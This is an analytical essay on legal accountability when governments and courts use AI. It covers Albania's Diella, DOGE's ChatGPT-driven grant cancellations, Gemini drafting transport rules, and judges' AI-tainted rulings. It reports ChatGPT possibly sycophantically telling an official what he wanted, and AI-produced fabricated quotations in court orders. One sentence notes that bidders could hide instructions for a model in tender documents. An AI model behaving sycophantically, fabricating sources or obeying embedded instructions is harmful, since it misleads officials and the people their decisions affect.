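Albania's president appoints the prime minister and the cabinet by decree. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella was not on the list when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet on 15 September. His decree instead made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The 12 September decree appointing Rama has a similar clause. Some news reports, including Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*, wrongly state that a decree made Diella a minister.

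Rama's own description also varied. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* quotes him saying that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a system that awards every tender.

On 18 September, parliament watched a recorded speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional Albanian dress. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, Rama had to give up part of his speaking time for it because the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. The speech included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out.

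DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every member of the cabinet to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear moral and political responsibility. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert DW interviewed, thinks a minister must be a physical person who is accountable to citizens. The rules on who is eligible to be a minister and which other posts a minister may not hold also make little sense for a program, which cannot hold another post.

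### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provided for. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

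Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) describes two procedural grounds for the court's rejection of the request. The clauses were addressed to one person, Rama, so they were not general rules of the kind the court can review in the abstract. The members of parliament could not bring a dispute about the division of powers because they had not shown that the decrees interfered with any of their own powers.

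The court also answered the claim that Diella did not qualify as a minister, saying that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the cabinet. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court as calling Diella a program that has no rights of its own and does not represent a real person. The rules on eligibility therefore do not apply to it. It is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. It also lacks the legal personality that the European Parliament once proposed for some robots.

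This reasoning oddly helped the government. The opposition had complained that Diella could not meet the requirements for ministers, and the court answered that they did not apply because Diella was not a minister. Rama could therefore keep using the title. Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that in November he told a forum in Paris that Albania had the first AI minister and was very happy with it.

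Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), they thought the court should have decided the substance of the case, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the law on how the government is organised, so it was not only a matter of image. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* makes clear that the majority did not rule the arrangement constitutional, though some headlines could give the opposite impression.

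The majority did set some limits on AI in public administration. A technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace an official's legal powers, and the official remains responsible for whatever the office does through the tool. Public bodies that use AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

The Albanian court's remarks keep an official answerable for what a machine does, whereas the majority in Pintarich's tax case let the Tax Office disown its letter. It is less clear how much the remarks will bind later governments, because the court never examined the merits. One judge who agreed with the result thought the court should have stopped after finding that the clauses were not general rules.

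No clear legal basis existed when Rama introduced Diella. KShH and SCiDEV (2025), two Albanian civil society organisations, found that the existing rules offered technical guidance but no clear legal duties and no mechanism for oversight or responsibility. AKSHI (2026), the state's information technology agency, ran a public consultation on a draft AI law from 29 May to 26 June 2026. AKSHI also built and operates Diella.

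### A chatbot with a plan for 2027

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. AKSHI developed it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella answers questions and helps people obtain official documents. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's figures of 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and 36,000 documents bearing Diella's digital seal.

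The title of minister does not seem to have changed Diella's work. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes Diella as technically still a chatbot. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. That same month, Diella won an award for government innovation in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries.

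The procurement system is a separate project, and in 2026 it was still mostly a plan. In May, Rama said that Albanian experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications and the World Bank had approved them, according to *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* (Albeu). In September, Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, said the project was "still in development", according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (El País, Uruguay, 2026). In mid-November, Rama announced that work on the system was beginning.

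Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj's official target is to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a government statement from September 2026. In a 7 October headline, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), she promises a start "within autumn" without naming a year, which could be read as 2026. Autumn 2027 is much more likely, because the government had barely started building the system by November. That date also fits Rama's statement in March, reported in NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), that the reform should be complete in 2027.

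The planned tasks are more modest than the original promise. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* mentions analysing risks and preparing documents. Diella would also manage a virtual file on each business, so companies would no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. An official who receives a risk analysis can still make the award herself. But if AI also prepares the documents that justify the award, she faces the same temptation as the Nevada referee to sign without working through them. In Paris, Rama said he still hoped for a procurement process that AI would carry out entirely.

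### Whom the police would arrest

Soon after the announcement, opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and suggested the programmer.

Mistakes and fraud should be handled differently. If an official honestly miscounts the points in a tender, the police do not usually arrest anyone, but the losing company needs someone to correct the award or pay compensation. The same could apply to a mistake by Diella. The decree makes Rama responsible for the whole system, and the court's ruling makes the office with the legal power to award the contract responsible for the award. Fraud requires intent, so the police would look for the person who rigged the system or used it to cheat.

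In December 2025, Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors were investigating six other people, including a senior police officer and three businessmen. They allege that AKSHI officials rigged tenders in return for bribes, so that a criminal group won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. The allegations also include the kidnapping and intimidation of a technology entrepreneur, Gerond Meçe, to make him withdraw from a tender. By September 2026 the authorities had frozen more than €40 million in assets.

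The allegations are against people and do not concern anything Diella produced. El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone had used Diella's platform for wrongdoing, so the case does not show that the system is corrupt. Prosecutors can pursue people connected to an AI system in the ordinary way when they suspect deliberate crimes, as this case shows. The allegations leave no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described.

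The investigation is still awkward for Rama. AKSHI reports directly to him, and if the allegations are true, the people who ran his anti-corruption system were corrupt. Rama has defended the agency's record, claiming that its online services saved Albanians more than €600 million and 7,000 years of queuing.

A human minister can also be hard to bring to court. Prosecutors have accused Belinda Balluku, Rama's deputy prime minister, of violating the equality of bidders in public tenders, and the special court suspended her from office. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court split four to four on Rama's challenge to the suspension, so it stood. In the court's announcement, reprinted in Java News' *Vendimmarrja e çështjes Balluku* (2026), the judges emphasise that ministers can be held responsible for breaking the law. But ministers have the same immunity as members of parliament, and Rama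 opposed lifting Balluku's. Having a person in the post makes prosecution possible, although whether it happens may still depend on the minister's political allies.

The clearest complaint about Diella itself comes from Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses. She says she agreed to let e-Albania use them for a year, and that nobody asked her about using them for a minister. She has sued for €1 million, and the government calls her claim baseless. The defendants are the cabinet, Rama, AKSHI and a company involved in producing the avatar, but not Diella.

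### Software without cousins

Rama calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everyone knows someone and fair dealing is difficult. He argues that software has no friends, doesn't accept coffees and doesn't fear reprisals. Diella's script for parliament included the claim that Diella had no relatives to favour. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), the government's case is that Diella reduces corruption by limiting human discretion in tenders.

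This argument has some merit. An official who scores bids for "quality" can add a few points for her cousin's company, and the favouritism would be hard to prove. A program that applies fixed criteria to every bid can't be bribed, because it has no use for money, and the cousin has nobody to ask for a favour at that stage.

A bidder who relies on family connections may instead go to whoever sets the criteria. Suppose two companies bid for a road contract. Company A asks €8 million and has five years' experience, while company B asks €10 million and has ten. The tender gives up to 60 points for price and 40 for experience. The lowest price and the longest experience earn full points, and the other bid is scored in proportion. Company A gets 60 plus 20, or 80 points, and company B wins with 48 plus 40, or 88. If the tender had given 80 points for price and 20 for experience, A would have won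 by 90 to 84. An official who wants B to win can choose the first set of weights, and software that applies them correctly will select B.

Other kinds of corruption happen outside the software. If criminals frighten a bidder into withdrawing, as prosecutors allege happened to Meçe, the program compares the remaining bids fairly and may choose the criminals' company. Using a language model to read the bids could also create a new weakness, because a bidder might hide instructions for the model in the documents.

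Automation can also concentrate opportunities for corruption. Someone who can secretly change a national system could affect every tender, while a dishonest evaluator can affect only those she works on. Jorida Tabaku, a Democratic Party member of parliament, fears that AI in a system without integrity would become a black box that centralises power. Rama joked in Berlin that Diella was his daughter and "very loyal to her father", which did little to calm this fear.

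So far there is no evidence from actual tenders either way. In May 2026 Rama said that the number of winning companies had risen relative to the number of tenders, which he took as a sign of wider access. Even if that is right, AI can't be the reason, since the AI procurement system did not exist yet. He also mentioned another reform, which moved tenders out of the ministries and gave a large role to a central purchasing body. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, thinks it is too early to assess Diella and that people should judge it by whether it detects irregularities and unqualified bidders. Detecting such problems is a better use for the system than awarding contracts, because an investigator can check a warning before anyone acts on it.

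Rama praises Diella because reprisals can't intimidate it, but the threat of punishment can't deter it either and can only influence the people who build and run it. Someone needs to check those people's work, but DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

Rama's plans have since moved towards more checking. In mid-November 2026 he announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him as saying that, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", the process would not end on Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns could check it by hand. A losing bidder could then see how the points were calculated, but would still need an official who had chosen the weights and had to explain why price counted for 60 points instead of 80.

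## Chatbots in US grant cancellations and rule drafting

In the spring of 2025, two US officials used ChatGPT to help pick humanities grants to cancel, and a federal judge later had to decide who had made those choices. ChatGPT had no official role in the government, unlike Diella, which had a minister's title but no contracts to award. The US Transportation Department has since planned to draft safety rules with another chatbot, Google's Gemini. People bound by a rule may never learn that a chatbot helped write it, whereas someone whose grant is cancelled at least knows she has lost it.

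### One question for every grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and documentaries. Outside experts review applications, followed by a council of private citizens, before the agency's chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, where the recipient had broken the terms.

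In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with DEI and related subjects. In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's new cost-cutting body. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

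Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable. The judge's ruling in the case, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), describes the method. Fox submitted each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh read none of the applications.

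These are some of the projects that got a "Yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
| --- | --- |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | The industry influenced officials, followed by "#DEI" |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes DEI |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
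| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on black Americans after the Civil War | The event affected black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | Recognising these veterans is in line with DEI |

A reading programme for veterans and others in West Texas got a "No", because it "focuses on veterans".

The words "at all" probably explain many of these answers. Putting old concerts online lets more people hear them, which has something to do with inclusion, and Fox's format did not allow an answer such as "barely". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT also inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a fault known as sycophancy, but nobody tested whether that happened here by asking the question neutrally. A prompt about each project's main purpose might have spared the Boston Pops, but it would not have made the cancellations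 lawful, because McMahon objected to the use of DEI as a reason for cancelling grants, however accurately anyone applied it.

### The official who signed and the officials who decided

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, had legal authority over its grants. He received the finished spreadsheets, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the reasons in them. On 1 April 2025 he emailed Fox to argue that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

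Fox sent the cancellation letters from an address outside the agency. DOGE staff had typed McDonald's signature at the end. One version said the NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda, and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. McMahon calls the signature a "fig leaf". Some accounts still attribute the cancellations to McDonald. Middle Tennessee State University's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* says he cancelled the grants on information from "subordinates", the reverse of the relationship the judge found.

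Human review had little effect here. McDonald knew enough to notice that some of the reasons made no sense, but he could not overrule DOGE. Fox could have rejected ChatGPT's answers, but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's effect on the outcome is harder to judge. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) treats the chatbot's outputs as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. McMahon counts 1,057 that ended purely because of the DEI label. The other 400 or so seem to have been cancelled mainly because the previous administration had awarded them, and McDonald testified that the aim was as clean a slate as possible. Many of the 1,057 might have been cancelled anyway. Fox testified that he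 used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI, which sounds more like collecting reasons for a decision than making one.

### "It was ChatGPT"

Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grant holders sued, and McMahon ruled for them on 7 May 2026. McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants. McMahon also found that cancelling grants because of the views they expressed violated the First Amendment, and that choosing which grants to cancel by race, religion or sex violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

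The government had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character who blamed the devil for her behaviour, and to lawyers who file invented citations and then blame a chatbot. She said ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and its classifications were the government's, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its own.

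If an agency bought a ready-made screening product, the supplier would have written the prompt and set the criterion, but the agency would still have chosen the product and acted on the results. In the equal-protection part of her ruling, McMahon relies mainly on that last step. She reasons that the classifications became the government's own when officials adopted them in an official action. By that reasoning, Nevada would be responsible for an unemployment ruling that a referee signs, whoever wrote the drafting tool's instructions. But McMahon is a trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow her.

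Fox also made the case easier by testifying that he agreed with ChatGPT about a documentary on Jewish women's slave labour in the Holocaust, because it concerned "marginalized female voices". An official who had never looked at the answers could not have agreed with them. In Pintarich's tax case, the agency could disown its letter because the officer had not mentally reached a conclusion. Under McMahon's reasoning, an agency would probably be bound by its letter even if the official had never looked at the chatbot's answers, since she found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed the answers they adopted.

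Two people had decided to act on whatever the chatbot produced, so the responsibility gap that Matthias described did not arise, even though nobody could have predicted that the chatbot would flag a whaling museum. McMahon did not need to ask whether ChatGPT was to blame.

McMahon's ruling did not give the grant holders the reasons they had lacked. ChatGPT had linked a medical humanities course at Georgetown University to DEI on the grounds that it would improve students' well-being, and McMahon found it "simply impossible to know what to say about this one". McDonald could not explain why an encyclopedia of Virginia had kept its grant when other projects that touched on inclusiveness had lost theirs.

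The cancellations harmed grant holders. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a 1962 temple theft, alleges that the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university for a $60,000 grant. The grant was cancelled four weeks before her leave was due to begin. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, so the ruling does not require either of them to pay anything.

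McMahon permanently barred the government from carrying out the cancellations. She also ordered it to withdraw the letters, but the government does not have to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that it was unclear on the day of the ruling whether the government would appeal.

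### How the prompts came to light

The court did not know about the prompts at first. An agency whose decision is challenged must hand over the record of how it reached that decision. The NEH's first version had 27 documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon held that this could not be the whole record, because it contained no explanation written at the time of how anyone had chosen which grants to cancel. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, and the lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath.

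In a preliminary ruling in 2025, before this evidence emerged, McMahon already thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech, but not yet on their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers. They later won that claim with the help of the internal emails and testimony, and they added the equal-protection claim only after seeing the evidence. So they could probably have won on free speech without the prompts, but not on everything else. Ascher points out that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

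The plaintiffs were also lucky that Fox had pasted ChatGPT's answers word for word into his spreadsheets. If he had read them on the screen and typed only a list of grants, the plaintiffs would have found much less evidence. The scholarly associations asked for penalties because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had allegedly failed to keep messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. McMahon assumed that some messages were missing but refused to impose penalties because the associations had not shown that the loss hurt their case or that anyone had meant to hide evidence.

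### A draft rule in 20 minutes

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees attended a demonstration of how Gemini could draft regulations. ProPublica reported the plan the following month, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, several of whom spoke anonymously. The department did not comment.

According to one employee who attended, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency publishes to invite comments on a planned rule. One employee recalled that the result seemed to lack the text of the rule itself.

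Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues in January 2026 that producing a draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. He wanted the department to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. This work can now take months or years.

Staff objected that a rule writer needs to know the subject as well as the statutes, earlier regulations and court decisions that bear on it. The department's rules help keep aircraft in the air and gas pipelines from exploding, so an error could kill people. One employee thought the staff's job would become proofreading. Mike Horton, the department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. People expect mistakes in an intern's draft but may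 read Gemini's fluent writing less suspiciously, so Gemini may be more dangerous in that respect.

The 30-day target could leave enough time to check a single rule. A lawyer who can verify five pages an hour would need 20 hours for a 100-page draft. But Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", and ten such drafts a month would take 200 hours, which is longer than a lawyer's full working month. The department had also lost over 100 lawyers since Trump returned to office.

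It isn't clear how far the plan has gone. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule was still unpublished in January 2026, so outsiders could not judge it. Zerzan called his department "the point of the spear". Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

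DOGE also wanted to use AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, according to a leaked presentation that ProPublica describes and The Washington Post first reported in July 2025. The software would draft the documents needed for each repeal, and lawyers would edit them. The grants exercise suggests how such a tool could go wrong. An agency might ask a model whether a statute requires each regulation. A "No" would not by itself be a reason for repeal, because Congress often allows an agency to make a safety rule without requiring it to. The question is still more sensible than Fox's, and the answers could help staff find obsolete rules.

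### Reasonable and reasonably explained

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a court can strike down an agency's rule if it is "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means unreasonable or not reasonably explained. In the leading case, *State Farm* (1983), an agency within the Transportation Department had repealed a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Most carmakers planned to fit detachable belts, and the agency doubted that these would do much good. The Supreme Court held that even if the agency was right, it should have considered requiring airbags alone.

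Whether it is making a rule or repealing one, an agency must examine the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem and connect its choice to the facts. A tool that only identifies which rules an agency may repeal therefore does a small part of this work.

At the demonstration in December, the presenter reportedly said that most of a rule's preamble is "word salad" that Gemini could produce. The preamble is the introduction, where the agency gives its evidence and reasons and, in a final rule, answers the public's comments. Judges look there when someone challenges a rule as arbitrary. If Gemini writes the preamble and nobody reviews it carefully, the department has delegated the part most likely to determine whether the rule survives.

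The reasons must also be genuine. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court rejected this explanation because it did not match the evidence of how officials had decided. It is unclear how this principle applies to a preamble written by Gemini. Cabinet secretaries seldom write their own preambles. An official who reads Gemini's reasons, checks them against the evidence and accepts them has arguably adopted them. If she only skims the draft, the department may be offering reasons that nobody held, though unlike the government in the census case, it is not hiding a different motive.

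McMahon didn't settle this, because she never applied the arbitrary-and-capricious test to the grants. Two Supreme Court emergency orders in 2025 had raised doubts about whether trial courts like hers could hear such claims about grants, and the plaintiffs could get the same relief on other grounds. Those doubts concern claims for money under government contracts, so they should not prevent a court from applying the test to a safety rule.

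### AI use that nobody can detect

Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it makes sense for agencies to try these tools, but with plenty of scepticism. She has also pointed out that challengers cannot contest AI use they cannot detect.

Suppose the Transportation Department proposes that companies inspect certain gas pipelines every seven years. Gemini has written the preamble, which cites accident data and concludes that seven years balances safety against cost. No official considered a five-year interval. A safety group can argue that the data support a shorter interval, but it can't know that no official weighed the alternatives.

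The department would clearly be responsible for the rule, whoever drafted it, but the grants case is less help in finding out how the department arrived at seven years. McMahon ordered the NEH to produce more documents partly because its first record contained no explanation. A preamble by Gemini would contain pages of explanation, so a judge would have less reason to suspect that anything was missing. Courts normally presume that an agency's record is complete, and agencies usually withhold earlier drafts as internal deliberation. The department could try to withhold Gemini's drafts and the prompts on the same basis.

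Commenters could still catch many of Gemini's errors, such as an invented study or a misread statute, by checking the sources, and the department has to respond to serious objections before it makes the rule final. They do not need to know how an error got there. But they could not tell whether anyone had considered a well-written reason in the proposal. Volokh, who would judge an AI's opinions by how persuasive they are, might not mind. The omission could matter later, when a company asks for an exemption or an accident raises doubts about the interval, and no one at the department knows why it chose seven years.

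### Where chatbots could help, and what agencies should disclose

There is a good case for giving rule writers AI tools. Slow rulemaking also harms people, since a dangerous practice can stay legal for years while an agency works on the rule against it. Federal agencies already use AI to translate documents, analyse data and sort public comments. Ascher thinks that language models could also review research, set out competing views, look for weaknesses in a draft and write legal and policy analyses. If the Transportation Department had been able to ask a model in 1981 what alternatives its repeal had overlooked, the model would very likely have listed airbags.

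Ascher's main condition is that agencies use a model only as far as accountable officials can check its work, which they can do without repeating all of it. If a model sorts 10,000 comments by topic, staff could read a random 200. Four misplaced comments would suggest an error rate of about 2 percent, which may be acceptable if nobody relies on the sorting alone to dismiss an objection. A preamble is harder to check by sampling, because one overlooked alternative can invalidate the whole rule.

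The detection problem calls for disclosure, since checks by officials do not solve it. Federal agencies already publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry about drafting rules with Gemini would not show what the model contributed to a particular rule. Australia's new duty to mention automated decisions in privacy policies has the same weakness. It would be more useful to require agencies to publish the prompts and the model's output alongside the proposed rule, and to name the official who checked them. The safety group could then see whether anyone had asked about five years.

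Agencies would have some reason to resist a duty to disclose. Opponents of a rule could search hundreds of prompts for an embarrassing question, and staff might avoid useful tools or use them on their own phones. Limiting the duty to output that supplies a reason or a classification would reduce this risk, since the public doesn't need to see routine edits such as punctuation fixes. Even that limited duty would have covered Fox's spreadsheet. Without having to sue, the people who wanted to restore the Boston Pops recordings would have learned in April 2025 that they had lost their grant because their project shared cultural heritage.

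## Who answers when a judge relies on AI

A litigant who suspects that a judge used a chatbot is in a worse position than the scholars who sued over the humanities grants. The scholars' lawyers could question Fox under oath and read his spreadsheets, but American courts don't normally let anyone question a judge about how she reached a decision. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a Nevada litigant tried to sue the judge instead. A federal court held in August 2026 that he could not sue her, even if she had left the ruling entirely to AI.

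### Five motions and a missing phrase

In *No Can Sue*, Yona describes a family case before a Nevada state judge, Mari Parlade, in which one party was T. Matthew Phillips, a lawyer licensed in California. Parlade denied five of Phillips's motions in one document. She called them frivolous because they lacked the phrase "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES", which the court's local rules require. Phillips replied that his motions did include the phrase, but not in capitals. He concluded that an AI had checked the motions and that Parlade had not looked at the result.

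This is thin evidence. A language model would probably recognise the phrase with or without capitals, whereas an ordinary text search or a hurried clerk could easily miss it. Phillips's record did not help him. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), this was at least his tenth federal case about alleged misconduct connected with the state courts, and he had won none. The court asked why it should not restrict him from filing more. Phillips (2025), in *Plaintiff’s Response to Order to Show Cause*, accepted restrictions but asked the court to call him "hyper-litigious" instead of "vexatious". He also maintained that his claim about AI raised a new legal question, which it probably did. Judge Gloria Navarro answered that question without finding out whether Parlade had used AI.

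### Why Phillips could not sue

Under judicial immunity, American judges do not have to pay damages for their judicial acts, even if a ruling was wrong, malicious or beyond their authority. Almost every contested case has a loser, and if every loser could sue the judge, she might start deciding cases to protect her savings.

The protection is very broad. *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978) concerned an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing and did not tell the girl, who went into hospital believing doctors would remove her appendix. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue him, because judges normally act on petitions and no law had clearly put this one outside his court's power.

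There are two exceptions, the first of which is for acts that are not judicial. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge did not have this immunity for dismissing a probation officer, because managing staff is administrative work. The second is for a judge who acts in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". In the standard example, a probate judge, who deals with wills, tries someone for a crime. A criminal judge who convicts someone of an offence that does not exist has only exceeded his powers, so he remains immune.

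Phillips invoked both exceptions, arguing that a ruling made without any human thought was not a judicial act and that a judge who had delegated the whole decision had no jurisdiction. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by considering whether it is a normal judicial function, happened in the judge's chambers, and concerned a case before the judge, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Navarro found that issuing a ruling was clearly a normal judicial function. The dispute concerned Phillips's own case, and he had not alleged that anything happened outside Parlade's chambers. He also cited no authority for his argument about jurisdiction.

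The test concerns the kind of act, regardless of how much thought went into it. The majority in Pintarich's tax case required a mental process before a letter could count as a decision. On that view, Phillips's first argument has some force. Navarro's approach is closer to Kerr's dissent, under which an office's ordinary practices determine whether it has made a decision.

Navarro did not find that Parlade had used AI, and she did not approve of judges using it. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* stresses both points. Other trial courts don't have to follow her ruling, but they probably will. The previous October, the Ninth Circuit (2025), the appeals court above hers, had rejected another lawsuit on grounds of judicial immunity in a decision it did not think worth publishing as a precedent.

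### What appeals, writs and discipline can repair

Volokh, who reported the case in Reason, points out that a litigant can still appeal in the state courts, ask a higher state court for an extraordinary writ, or use the disciplinary process.

An appeal can replace the ruling. A higher court could read Phillips's motions, see whether they contained the phrase and decide whether the rule requires capitals. It would not need to know whether a machine had made the mistake. But if a court wrongly stops a father's weekends with his daughter and the reversal takes a year, the appeal cannot restore the time he lost with her.

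Appeals are also weaker where the ruling depends on how the trial judge assessed the witnesses. Suppose two parents disagree about who usually looked after the children, and the ruling favours the mother because she was the more believable witness. An appeals court will seldom revisit that finding, because the trial judge watched both parents testify. If a chatbot had produced the finding from a transcript and the judge had only signed it, the appeals court would be deferring to an impression of the parents that the judge never formed. An appeals court may reverse a ruling if the judge failed to exercise her own discretion, but the father would need evidence of that, and he has only the text of the ruling.

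An extraordinary writ is a higher court's order that a judge do something the law requires or stop doing something it forbids. It could require a judge to consider a motion herself before the case continues, which would be useful if she seems to be sending every motion to a chatbot. Higher courts grant writs sparingly, usually when an ordinary appeal would come too late to help, and they too would want evidence.

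Disciplining a judge does not change the ruling. State disciplinary bodies can generally reprimand a judge, and in serious cases a state can remove one. In the federal courts, the chief judge of the region screens complaints and can dismiss them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a Justice Department complaint against Judge James Boasberg was dismissed this way. The complainant can then ask a council of other judges to review the dismissal. In the Judicial Council of the Ninth Circuit's *In re Complaint of Judicial Misconduct*, nine judges found no basis for overturning one. A chief judge can dismiss a complaint that merely disputes a ruling, but a complaint that the judge never considered the case at all might get further if someone could prove it.

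### Two federal orders withdrawn in July 2025

Two federal judges did issue rulings containing errors made by AI, and later admitted it. None of the routes on Volokh's list corrected them.

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent him a letter listing errors in his opinion. Neals had quoted statements that the defendants said they had never made, attributed quotations to court decisions that did not contain them, and said courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that Lichtman did not ask Neals to reconsider the result. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the letter and filed a corrected one on 19 August, according to Law360's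 *In re CorMedix Inc. Securities Litigation*.

By then, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had cited the opinion to support their own case, and they had to withdraw the citation (Today's General Counsel, *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*). Precedent makes this kind of mistake worse in a court than in a benefits office, where a bad letter normally affects one person.

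The other order, issued by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi on 20 July, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. It named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the record. Both sides noticed the errors, according to Magnolia Tribune, and the state asked for a correction two days later. Wingate replaced the order the following day. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the courts, objected in *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* that he had backdated the new version and removed the original from the public docket. When the state asked him to preserve the original and clarify what had happened, he refused, calling the mistakes "clerical".

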